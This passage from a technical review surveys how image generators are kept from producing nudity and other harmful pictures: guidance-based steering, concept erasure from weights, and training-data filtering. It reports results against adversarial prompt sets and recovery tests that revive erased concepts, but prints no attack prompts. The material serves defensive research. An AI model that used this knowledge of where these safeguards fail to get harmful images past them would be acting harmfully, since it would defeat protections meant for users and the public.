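Let P be the probability that the forming picture is unsafe, so that b = P / (1 − P). The difference E_data − E_unsafe equals (1 − P)(E_safe − E_unsafe). Multiplied by b, it gives a correction proportional to P, and multiplied by a constant, one proportional to 1 − P. A fixed negative prompt therefore pushes hardest on pictures that are already safe, and its push fades as a picture becomes clearly unsafe. At s = 7.5 the weight is too high until P reaches about 87%, and too low after that. (Ordinary guidance overshoots as well and the pictures usually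 survive it, so the excess may cost some quality without ruining the result.)

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) makes the strength depend on a running estimate of P. The odds are hard to use near P = 1 because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a small error in the estimate there changes the weight greatly. *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) caps P at 0.8 when it runs dynamic negative guidance, so the odds never exceed 4. According to Kim and colleagues, the method also needs extra training to obtain the unsafe prediction, while the Safe Denoiser does not.

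### What the working version leaves out

Nobody can compute the exact E_safe for a large model, so Kim and colleagues approximate it, and each approximation weakens the guarantee.

The method estimates E_unsafe as a weighted average of example images, with more weight on examples that better fit the current noisy image. For nudity, the examples were 515 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts and NudeNet scored above 0.6. The method does not work on unsafe images unlike any of the examples. Because the examples came from the model under test, they were probably a better match than an operator could expect from other sources.

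The weight b is a bigger problem because its denominator requires a sum over all safe training images, which may number in the billions. Kim and colleagues replace everything except p_unsafe(x_t) with a hand-tuned constant, η, which makes the weight too small when the noisy image doesn't resemble any safe image. In the two-point example, an η of 0.556 gives the correct b of 1/3. For a different noisy image, with the same likelihood of 0.6 under the unsafe image but only 0.02 under the safe one, the correct b is 3.33, but the approximation still gives 1/3. E_data is now 7.7, and the corrected value is 6.9 instead of 0.

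In text-to-image generation, the program also sets b to zero below a chosen threshold and applies the correction only during roughly the first fifth of denoising. Kim and colleagues found that applying it late hurt quality, because an average of unsafe pictures is a poor guide to fine detail. This timing suits a prompt for nudity, which determines the subject from the start. With an empty prompt, P begins near the share of unsafe images in the training data, perhaps 1%, and rises only as an unsafe picture forms. The exact b would therefore be tiny at first and grow later, possibly after the correction has ended.

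### Results with and without text

On MMA-Diffusion, the set of 1,000 adversarial nudity prompts on which *Decoupled Safety Control* tested its add-on, Kim and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if NudeNet scored it above 0.6. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 the rates were:

| | Without SAFREE | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Safe Denoiser | 0.962 | 0.601 |
| With the Safe Denoiser | 0.633 | 0.469 |

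The two methods perform about equally well alone and better together, which makes sense because one works on the text and the other on the image. The Safe Denoiser adds only 0.02 seconds to the 3.18 seconds needed per image. On Stable Diffusion 3 and a smaller set of adversarial prompts, it lowered the rate from 0.304 to 0.203, while SAFREE lowered it to 0.278.

The gain was modest for a wider range of harms. Kim and colleagues used 3,000 example images and 10,000 prompts in seven categories, and the average probability of inappropriate content fell from 0.223 to 0.187. Adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average from 0.153 to 0.144, but the score for illegal activity rose from 0.144 to 0.161.

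The unconditional experiment used the face model whose output was 64.0% female. Kim and colleagues gave the Safe Denoiser 1,000 photographs of women as examples to avoid, applied it at every step, and generated 1,000 faces. The female share fell to 55.6%, whereas an exact E_safe would have reduced it to zero.

A competing method, Sparse Repellency, pushes the predicted picture away from any example that comes within a set distance. It reduced the share to 53.1% but damaged the faces, with an FID of 130.5 compared with 109.1 for the undefended model and 96.6 for the Safe Denoiser. Kim and colleagues measured FID against photographs of men, so part of the Safe Denoiser's improvement reflects the change in proportions.

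This is the closest anyone has come to testing the Safe Denoiser on an empty prompt, and the effect was small. Nudity might be easier to avoid, because men's and women's faces overlap heavily and removing the majority of a distribution is much harder than removing a rare part of it. If 1,000 in a million unconditional pictures were harmful, a reduction like the one for faces would leave about 870, and a reduction like the one for the MMA-Diffusion prompts would leave about 660.

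Stronger steering also degrades pictures of other subjects. In another experiment without text, Kim and colleagues used a class-label model and tried to prevent pictures of Chihuahuas. The Safe Denoiser reduced the share of pictures generated under that label in which a classifier recognised a Chihuahua from 68% to zero. But the share of correctly recognised pictures for the other 999 classes fell from 76% to 14%. A defence that did this to a text-to-image model would be unusable, so the result gives operators little guidance on how strong a setting they could use in practice.

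### The extension to flow models

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, extend the idea to flow-matching models by adding a repulsive term to the predicted velocity at each step. If x is the current state and y_1 to y_N are the unsafe examples, the term is proportional to

Z(x) · (x − Σ_i w_i y_i)

Z(x) is the average similarity between x and the examples, and the weights w_i are largest for the nearest examples. The push therefore points away from the unsafe images that the current state most resembles, and it weakens with distance from them. Kim, Kim and Park prove that the Safe Denoiser's correction, as implemented in its code, is a special case of this push up to a scale factor. Since the term contains no text, it should still apply when the prompt is empty, but all their experiments use prompts.

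They also give a mathematical argument for pushing early. They model the boundary between safe and unsafe pictures and ask how much guidance will carry a picture a set distance inside the safe region by a deadline. Guidance at time u counts with a weight

w(u) = exp( ∫ L dτ ), integrated from u to the deadline

where L limits how fast the ordinary flow can move a picture near the boundary. The weight is largest at the start, so the same amount of guidance achieves more there. In their tests, guidance during only the first 20% or 40% of sampling gave the lowest unsafe rates.

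The proof assumes that the push points in the right direction near the boundary and that the ordinary flow is weak there. To allow switching guidance off after the deadline, it also assumes that the unguided flow keeps safe pictures safe. This may fail for an unconditional picture that could still become either safe or unsafe at the deadline.

On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, *Safety-Guided Flow* combined with SAFREE reduced the unsafe rate to 0.423, compared with 0.469 for the Safe Denoiser. With SLD, the rates were 0.297 and 0.481. These nudity tests used many sampling steps and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is not a flow model. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that with only four steps, none falls within the original guidance window, the first 20% of sampling, so guidance has to cover the whole run.

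*Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) gives another rule for flow models, in which guidance strength varies with the local ratio of unwanted to wanted density. This rule is closer to the theorem's b than a fixed schedule is.

### TraSCE

TraSCE, the method that Jain and colleagues built to cope with guidance collapse, needs no example images. It uses the rule e = e_null + s (e_prompt − e_neg) and adds a second correction, which changes the noisy image directly. At each step the program computes

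L = −exp( −δ² / 2σ² )

where δ is the distance between e_prompt and e_neg and σ sets how close they must be for the correction to matter. It then moves the noisy image a little in the direction that lowers L, which makes δ smaller. If the two predictions are far apart, the exponential is almost zero and the picture hardly changes.

Jain and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five sets of prompts, and report the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity:

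| Prompt set | No defence | Negative prompt | SLD, strongest setting | SAFREE | TraSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, short version | 93.7 | 34.7 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 2.1 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 36.4 | 16.6 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 24.0 | 35.8 | 40.8 | 4.0 |
| UnLearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 0.7 |
| I2P | 17.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All the prompt sets except I2P are adversarial. SAFREE's rate on MMA-Diffusion was 36.4% in one paper but 60.1% in Kim and colleagues' tests, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. On the short Ring-A-Bell prompts, changing the rule alone lowered the rate from 34.7% to 11.6%, and adding the second correction lowered it to 2.1%.

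Violence was harder to suppress. The rate fell from 99.6% to 50.0%. The strongest SLD setting lowered it to 40.4% but degraded image quality much more.

On FLUX.1-dev, TraSCE cut the rate from 83.2% to 9.5% on the short Ring-A-Bell prompts and from 11.8% to 0.8% on MMA-Diffusion. NudeNet's detections on I2P fell from 605 to 10. Image quality on ordinary captions barely changed on either model, with FID rising from 16.7 to 17.4 on Stable Diffusion and from 20.4 to 21.4 on FLUX. TraSCE increased generation time per picture from 5.5 to 14.3 seconds on Stable Diffusion and from 29.6 to 47.6 seconds on FLUX.

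Many adversarial prompts are strings of seemingly random tokens. Jain and colleagues concede that TraSCE can produce less coherent pictures for these prompts than its competitors do. They see this as a trade-off, since the more natural pictures from other methods sometimes still contained nudity. One would also expect this loss of coherence if e_null had become dominant.

With an empty prompt, TraSCE's rule becomes e_null + s (e_null − e_neg), which pushes away from nudity. But its second correction reduces δ, which is now the distance between e_null and e_neg, and in the simple two-group case that distance shrinks as P rises. The correction could therefore nudge a picture that already resembles nudity further toward it. Falling back on e_null would not help, because e_null and e_neg nearly agree at that point. The push away from nudity may well outweigh this nudge, but an operator could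 avoid the risk by leaving out the second correction whenever the prompt is empty.

### Checking the picture as it forms

A program can also steer according to what the picture shows. In *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026), the operator writes a list of forbidden concepts. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one and uses CLIP or a vision-language model to compute the probability that this estimate shows anything on the list. If the probability is above 0.5, the program adds some fresh noise and moves the picture in the direction that lowers the probability.

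The check uses only the estimated picture and the list, so it works the same way for an empty prompt at any guidance scale. Tan and colleagues found that the scores for safe and unsafe prompts separated early in sampling, and that a named person's face was already visible at step 10 of 50. An unconditional estimate has no prompt to determine its subject, so it stays a blend of many subjects for longer. The probability would therefore probably cross 0.5 later, when fewer steps are left to change the picture.

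Na and colleagues describe a simpler version that has no threshold and adds the gradient of the log safety score at every step. They warn that this can distort the output even if the classifier ranks pictures correctly, because the formula treats the score as a true probability. With an empty prompt, the distortion would affect every picture, including the great majority that needed no correction.

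## Erasing a concept from the model's weights

Steering during sampling depends on the software that runs the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out. Concept erasure builds the defence against a chosen concept, such as nudity or one painter's style, into the weights. Most erasure methods train only the prediction that the model makes when someone names the concept, and an empty prompt doesn't use that prediction.

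### A target beyond the unconditional prediction

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), whose training target many later methods have borrowed. It needs no pictures, only a short text that names the concept. Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes:

1. The changing copy starts to generate a picture from the concept's name and stops partway, which gives a noisy image.
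2. The frozen copy makes two predictions for this image, e_c with the concept's name and e_null with the null condition.
3. The program combines the two into a target and adjusts the changing copy so that its own prediction for the concept's name moves closer to it.

The target is

e_null − η (e_c − e_null)

where η sets the strength of the erasure and is usually 1. This is the guidance formula with −η in place of s, and the negative scale gives a point on the far side of e_null from e_c. With e_null = (1, 0), e_c = (2, 0) and η = 1, the target is (0, 0). Training moves the response to the concept's name from (2, 0) toward (1, 0), where the name would have no effect, and on to (0, 0), where it has the opposite effect.

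Guidance then amplifies the reversed response. If e_null hasn't changed, typing the concept's name at s = 7.5 gives (1, 0) + 7.5 × (−1, 0) = (−6.5, 0). An unedited model gives nearly the same result, (−5.5, 0), with an empty prompt and the concept as its negative prompt, so ESD in effect makes the concept's name act like a negative prompt.

The e_null in the target comes from the frozen copy and serves only as a reference point. The training penalty doesn't include the unconditional prediction of the copy being trained. If the original model sometimes draws nudes from an empty prompt, nothing in the target discourages the edited model from doing the same.

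Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a probability distribution:

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

Here p(x) is the original unconditional distribution and p(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows concept c. Dividing by p(c | x) makes pictures of the concept rarer. ESD trains the model to draw from p_new when the prompt names the concept. Drawing from p_new under the null condition would instead protect people who type nothing.

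In the toy training set of 99% beaches and 1% burning houses, suppose that p(c | x) for the prompt "a burning house" is 0.9 when x shows a burning house and 0.01 when x shows a beach. With η = 1, the relative weights become 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011, for burning houses and 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 for beaches. An ideal ESD model prompted for a burning house at s = 1 therefore produces one about once in 9,000 pictures. Without a prompt, it produces one about once in 100 pictures, or 90 times as often.

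With prompts, the method worked well by the standards of 2023. NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 796 of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the I2P prompts, and in 134 after ESD. Gandikota and colleagues also tried greater strengths. At η = 1, ESD removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% of the nudity and lowered the accuracy by 34%.

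Later results are less consistent. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that a model with ESD generated more unsafe content than the same model without it.

Erasure also has little effect on concepts that the developer does not name. On I2P's violence prompts, erasing "nudity" lowered the average unsafe score only from 0.43 to 0.37, while erasing the 20-term list that safe latent diffusion uses lowered it to 0.24. Even a perfect erasure of nudity would therefore leave the violence that the model can produce from an empty prompt.

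### Which layers change

The network computes the conditional and unconditional predictions with the same weights, so an edit aimed at one can change the other. How much the other changes depends largely on which layers the developer edits.

The text enters through cross-attention layers, where each region of the picture supplies a query and two matrices turn each text vector into a key and a value. A region takes in the values whose keys match its query. Self-attention layers work similarly, but their keys and values come from other regions of the picture instead of the text.

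ESD has two versions: ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the rest of the denoising network. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, it disappeared mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. ESD-u also removed traces of it from pictures in the style of other painters. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for erasing an artist's style, where changes to other artists' styles are unwelcome, and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

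The I2P prompts allow a rough test of that advice, since many of them never refer to nudity directly. On the sexual prompts, the original model's average unsafe score was 0.35, compared with 0.23 for ESD-x and 0.12 for ESD-u, both at η = 3. ESD-u therefore seems more likely to reduce nudity from an empty prompt, although the I2P prompts still contain text that suggests what to draw.

UCE (Unified Concept Editing), a method from 2024, edits even less than ESD-x. It changes only the matrices that produce keys and values, and it calculates the new weights directly instead of training them. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write the calculation as the search for a matrix W that minimises

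Σ_erase ‖W c − W₀ c*‖² + λ₁ Σ_keep ‖W c − W₀ c‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W₀‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, c is the text vector of a concept, and c* is the vector of a substitute that the developer chooses. The first sum makes the new matrix's output for each erased concept match the output for its substitute. The second preserves the output for a list of other concepts, and the last term keeps the whole matrix close to the original.

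For a single erased concept whose vector has length 1, with no list of concepts to keep, the solution gives

W c = (W₀ c* + λ₂ W₀ c) / (1 + λ₂)

With λ₂ = 0.1, the output for the concept moves 91% of the way to the output for the substitute. Any text vector at right angles to c gives exactly the same output as before.

The substitute can be the empty string, as it was in Lu and colleagues' experiments. In that case, UCE deliberately makes the concept's name work almost like an empty prompt, so the edited model's safety depends on the unconditional prediction, which UCE was least designed to change.

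The method is also less effective on larger models. The key and value matrices hold 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL. After UCE erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL, an automatic check still recognised the style in 86% of pictures, compared with 100% before. Novello and Tonello's version, which sets most of the matrix entries to zero, lowered the figure to 72%, but recognition of Picasso's style, which they meant to keep, fell from 100% to 58%.

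*SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite route and changes only the self-attention layers. The network receives blank text throughout training, so the method trains the unconditional prediction directly. Each of the 100 training examples combines an explicit picture, the same picture with a thick mosaic over the exposed parts, and an unrelated harmless photograph. The network learns to turn a noisy version of the explicit picture into the mosaic one and to restore the harmless photograph normally. If an unconditional sample starts to become a nude, the edited model should therefore blur it.

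Changing e_null alone would be risky, because guidance subtracts it. Suppose the first component measures how strongly a prediction leads toward nudity, with e_prompt = (2, 0) and e_null = (1, 0). At s = 7.5 the result is (8.5, 0). If an edit moved e_null to (0, 0) and left e_prompt unchanged, the result would be (15, 0), and an explicit prompt would produce a more explicit picture. SafeGen can avoid this because both predictions use the self-attention weights.

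Li, Yang and colleagues report that SafeGen removed 99.4% of sexual content in tests with prompts. When *SafeGuider* tested the method on several sets of adversarial prompts, the removal rate ranged from 59% to 92%. These results show that training with blank text also changes how the model responds to prompts. The effect on an empty prompt should be at least as direct, since SafeGen trained on that input, but the benchmark contains only prompts with text.

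### Avoiding a concept or removing it

In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Lu and colleagues ask whether a model can still draw a concept after an edit to erase it. They describe two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the edit redirects the model's response to the concept's name but leaves its ability to draw the concept intact. In removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the input.

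Avoidance changes p(x | c), the distribution of pictures that the concept's name produces, but can leave the unconditional distribution p(x) unchanged. Removal lowers p(x) for pictures that show the concept, so only removal would protect someone who types nothing.

To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three painters' styles. The methods included ESD, UCE and gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept. Another method, task vectors, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. RECE repeats UCE's calculation to catch prompts that UCE missed, and STEREO trains against prompts that bring the concept back.

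In one test, the original model began a picture of the concept, ran 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and handed the unfinished picture to the erased model. An image classifier then checked whether the finished picture showed the object. The table gives the share that did, along with the classifier's accuracy on pictures of concepts that nobody had erased. (All the figures are for objects only, because Lu and colleagues judged styles by a similarity score.)

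| Method | Concept's name alone | Original model ran 5 steps | Original model ran 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

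The unedited model scored 78.0%. All seven erasure methods appear to work when the prompt simply names the concept. But with a start of only five steps, the model edited with UCE recovered more than half of the original model's ability to generate the concept, while the one edited with gradient ascent recovered almost none.

For methods that change the unconditional prediction, there is a strong objection to letting the original model take the first steps, because those steps help decide the subject and the erased model might have produced a different one. The objection is weaker for UCE and ESD-x. If an edit leaves e_null nearly unchanged, an unconditional draw from the erased model starts almost exactly as it would have in the original. Some draws will move toward the concept by chance, and the erased model will then finish them much as the original would have.

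Tests that search for inputs that can revive a concept gave a similar ranking. In one of them, UCE scored 71.2% and gradient ascent scored 0.6%. The methods' scores differed less when the task was to fill in a hidden part of a picture, ranging from 61.7% to 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. But the hidden square covered only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier saw the whole picture, so it could have recognized the object from the visible part.

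The methods that come closest to removal damage more of the model. Gradient ascent has the best score after five steps but the worst score on unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues had already limited it to 60 training steps, and to 10 for two of the objects, because longer runs ruin the model. STEREO doesn't fit neatly into one category, because it resembles removal after five steps but its score rises to 21.2% after ten.

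Some erasure methods degrade the model more than others. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares several on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron reached a perfect erasure score, but its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's own method, CeFlune, reached 96.83% erasure with a CLIP score of 24.57. However, those erasure scores come from prompting the models, so CeFlune may still be avoiding the target concepts rather than removing them.

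### Training both predictions

VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the prompted and unconditional predictions together. Each training pair consists of a picture showing the unwanted concept and the same picture after an image editor has removed it. For nudity, they used 109 pairs in which the editor added clothes and kept the pose and background unchanged.

During training, the program adds noise to the picture with the concept and calculates which noise estimate would lead to the picture without it. With x_0 for the original picture, x_ref for the edited one and ε for the added noise, the target is

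(x_t − √a_t · x_ref) / √(1 − a_t) = ε + √(a_t / (1 − a_t)) · (x_0 − x_ref)

The right-hand side is the true noise plus a multiple of whatever the editor removed, so the network learns to treat the nudity as noise.

An example with a single-value picture shows that this works. Let x_0 = 10, x_ref = 4, ε = 1 and a_t = 0.64, so √a_t = 0.8 and √(1 − a_t) = 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6, and the target is (8.6 − 0.8 × 4) / 0.6 = 9. A network that predicts 9 gives a clean value of (8.6 − 0.6 × 9) / 0.8 = 4, which is the edited picture x_ref.

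The program trains e_prompt and e_null on the same target. If both reach it, the difference between them is zero and guidance returns the target at any scale, including s = 0. Guidance collapse is harmless here because the remaining prediction is safe. A retention term also trains the network to match the frozen original's predictions on the edited pictures, half the time with the prompt and half without.

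Xiang and colleagues compared VisualErase with eight earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a text-free recovery test, which checks whether a model can still produce an erased concept without any text input. The table shows the share of cases that counted as recognisable nudity under the stricter rule described earlier.

| Model | Nudity with ordinary prompts | Nudity in the text-free test |
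|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 2.5% | 39.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| RECE | 0.8% | 41.5% |
| MACE | 0.0% | 43.2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 33.9% | 44.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Seven of the eight earlier methods nearly eliminate nudity in images from ordinary prompts, but none makes much difference without text. The percentages correspond to between 46 and 56 of 118 cases, compared with 50 for the unedited model, so the differences among these methods are too small to rank them. The gap between them and VisualErase is far too large to be chance, and it is also present with a different detector. NudeNet flagged at least 73.7% of cases for every other method, compared with 19.5% for VisualErase.

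STEREO and SalUn stand out because Lu and colleagues' five-step test had suggested that STEREO removes the concept, and SalUn resisted every prompt-based attack that Xiang and colleagues tried. Evidently, a model can withstand a thorough search for dangerous prompts and still be able to draw the concept.

General image quality fell slightly, with FID rising from 14.0 to 15.5, but the match between pictures and prompts did not change. Some of the pictures generated after the erasure show clothes, and others have a blur over the body that looks like censorship.

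An experiment on Van Gogh's style separates the contributions of the two predictions. The unedited model scored 76% in the text-free test.

| What Xiang and colleagues trained | Style recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted prediction only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Unconditional prediction only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with the retention term | 0% | 14.7 |

Training the prompted prediction achieved little, even with paired pictures and a better-defined target than ESD's. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the unconditional prediction. The drop from 2% to 0% is one case out of 50, so this test doesn't show that also training the prompted prediction helps. That training is still needed for prompts that name the painter.

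Developers might hesitate to train the unconditional prediction because the model uses it to generate every guided picture, so careless changes to it can spoil pictures of unrelated subjects. The FID column shows this damage, which the retention term repaired almost completely.

The choice of layers also mattered. When training used the full objective but changed only the cross-attention key and value matrices, which UCE edits, the test still recovered the style in 46% of cases. Changing all the cross-attention weights reduced this to 2%, and changing self-attention alone reduced it to 0%. A likely reason is that cross-attention keys and values depend only on the text, so for an empty prompt they are the same in every picture and can't respond to the image as it forms.

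### From recovery to ordinary empty prompts

The text-free test measures whether a model can still draw the erased concept, not how often it does so from an ordinary empty prompt. Suppose the original model draws a nude in 1 of 1,000 unconditional pictures. An erasure method could reduce that to 1 in a million and still fail the test if the model remains able to draw nudes.

VisualErase's perfect score, zero recoveries in 118 cases, is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 2.5%, and a different test might recover more. Xiang was also the first author of the papers that introduced the test. The test supplies no text, so it relies on the unconditional prediction, which VisualErase trains and most of its competitors do not. The comparison is therefore the one most favourable to VisualErase. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, and Xiang and colleagues used none of the test's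 outputs in training, but no independent group has repeated it yet.

A direct experiment would count harmful unconditional pictures before and after erasure. With 10,000 pictures in each set and an original rate of 1%, even halving the rate would produce a clear difference. Gandikota, Lu, Xiang and their colleagues all had the models needed for this, but none of them reports such a count.

The Van Gogh experiment, along with the reasoning that an empty prompt uses no other prediction, is the strongest evidence so far that training e_null would help with empty prompts. This is a good reason to prefer VisualErase or SafeGen to ESD-x or UCE for this purpose, but it is weaker evidence for any particular newer model, because nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. That 2022 model has separate layers for reading text and for comparing parts of the picture. FLUX and Stable Diffusion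 3.5 process text and picture in joint attention layers, so the choice between ESD-x and ESD-u has no exact counterpart there.

### Models that need only a few steps

Many current generators are distilled students that produce a picture in one to four steps instead of dozens. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tested whether erasure still works on them. They used 1,000 explicit prompts and two pairs of models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and they made FLUX SCFM themselves by distilling FLUX Dev. NudeNet flagged the following shares of pictures:

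| | SD 3.5 Large (28 steps) | SD 3.5 Turbo (4 steps) | FLUX Dev (50 steps) | FLUX SCFM (4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

The fast models are less safe in every row, but part of the gap existed before erasure. ESD reduced flagged pictures about as much on FLUX SCFM (74%) as on FLUX Dev (78%), and UCE reduced them more on Turbo (30%) than on Large (24%). The main evidence that distillation makes erasure harder comes from EraseAnything, a method designed for newer models, which reduced flagged pictures by 39% on Large and only 7% on Turbo.

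Ziv and Sharif trace part of the problem to the unconditional prediction. Two of the distillation methods they study never train it directly, but it shares its weights with the prompted prediction, so it drifts as those weights change. ESD then uses this drifting prediction as its reference point.

The prompted prediction also changes, because distillation often builds guidance into it. In the earlier example, e_null = (1, 0) and e_c = (2, 0). If a student has absorbed a guidance scale of 3.5, its prompted prediction is (1, 0) + 3.5 × (1, 0) = (4.5, 0). The ESD target at η = 1 is then (−2.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), a much larger change than the method's designers intended.

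Ziv and Sharif measured this effect by comparing e_c − e_null for "nudity" in each student and its slower relative. The cosine similarity between the two differences was 0.64 for FLUX SCFM and 0.30 for Turbo. For FLUX Schnell, a widely used fast model, it was 0.07 relative to FLUX Dev, but Schnell's developers haven't disclosed its teacher, which may not be FLUX Dev. The differences were up to about five times as long in the fast models. Ziv and Sharif present these measurements as a diagnosis and don't claim to establish the full cause.

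The paper's method, DICE, keeps the ESD target but trains evenly across noise levels, since the distortion is worst when the picture is almost pure noise. It also penalises the model for attending to the concept's words and for departing from its original predictions. DICE lowered the share of flagged images from 32.3% to 3.2% on Turbo and from 23.5% to 4.6% on FLUX Schnell, with a small loss of quality in four-step pictures. Adversarial prompts still brought nudity back in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the model and the attack.

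All three parts of the DICE training penalty use the concept's prompt. On a model such as FLUX Schnell, neither the distillation nor the erasure directly trains the model's prediction for an empty prompt.

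## Removing harmful images before training

Unlike concept erasure, which modifies a model that has already learned from harmful images, dataset curation changes the training data. A filter that halves the share of violent images in the dataset also halves their share among the images that the model is trained on without a caption. Curation therefore changes the unconditional distribution that the model learns, even if developers don't plan for empty prompts.

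### What remains after a filter

Let r be the harmful share of the raw images, R the share of harmful images that the filter removes, and F the share of harmless images that it removes by mistake. The harmful share of the images that remain is

r_kept = r (1 − R) / ( r (1 − R) + (1 − r)(1 − F) )

Suppose that 3% of a million images are harmful, which is roughly the share that LAION's makers flagged, and that the filter removes 95% of those and 5% of the rest:

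1. Of the 30,000 harmful images, the filter misses 1,500.
2. Of the 970,000 harmless images, it keeps 921,500.
3. The kept set has 923,000 images, of which 1,500, or about 0.16%, are harmful.

An ideal model trained on the kept set would produce about 1,600 harmful images in a million unconditional draws, compared with 30,000 before.

If the filter misses 10% of harmful images instead of 5%, the harmful share of the kept set doubles to 0.32%. If it wrongly removes 20% of harmless images instead of 5%, the share rises only to 0.19%, but the developer loses another 145,500 usable images. A developer who cares mainly about safety will therefore accept many false alarms to catch more harmful images.

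### Filtering and reweighting DALL·E 2's data

OpenAI accepted losing some harmless images when it filtered the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but that removing what a model has already learned is much harder.

OpenAI trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred examples of each. People then labelled images the classifiers had flagged, to reduce false alarms, and images that resembled harmful ones they were known to have missed. The finished filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

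OpenAI tested the filter by training two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, though OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI also warns that an unfiltered model might return such images for innocuous prompts, which is similar to the concern about empty prompts.

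The filter unintentionally increased the model's bias towards men. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspects that the raw data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

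Its answer was to give some of the remaining images more weight. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images show cats. If every dog counts twice in training, the balance returns. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate P, the probability that an image came from the unfiltered set and not the filtered one, and used the weight

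w = P / (1 − P)

An image with P = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. This weighting should matter even more without a prompt, because no text then specifies who appears in the image.

Reweighting can also undo the filtering. In the earlier example, harmful images are 3% of the raw set and 0.16% of the kept set, so a perfectly accurate classifier would give each surviving harmful image a weight of about 18. This would bring their weighted share back to 3%. OpenAI used a weak classifier that captures only broad categories, so that it would not learn the filter's rule.

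OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, because earlier models sometimes copied pictures that appeared many times in the data. The retrained model copied nothing when OpenAI gave it 50,000 prompts from the training set, and people slightly preferred its pictures. Deduplication should also help with empty prompts, since models are more likely to generate pictures that are repeated in the data. If a picture appears 1,000 times, keeping a single copy makes an ideal model about a thousand times less likely to generate it.

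### Stable Diffusion 2

In late 2022, Stability AI released a version of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered images. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers removed explicit pornographic material using LAION's detector, which scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. They set the threshold at 0.1 and trained the model from scratch on the remaining images. That threshold is strict, since Ziv and Sharif call even 0.2 conservative. A threshold of 0.2 still kept over 90% of LAION-Pop, a smaller dataset that they used to train FLUX SCFM.

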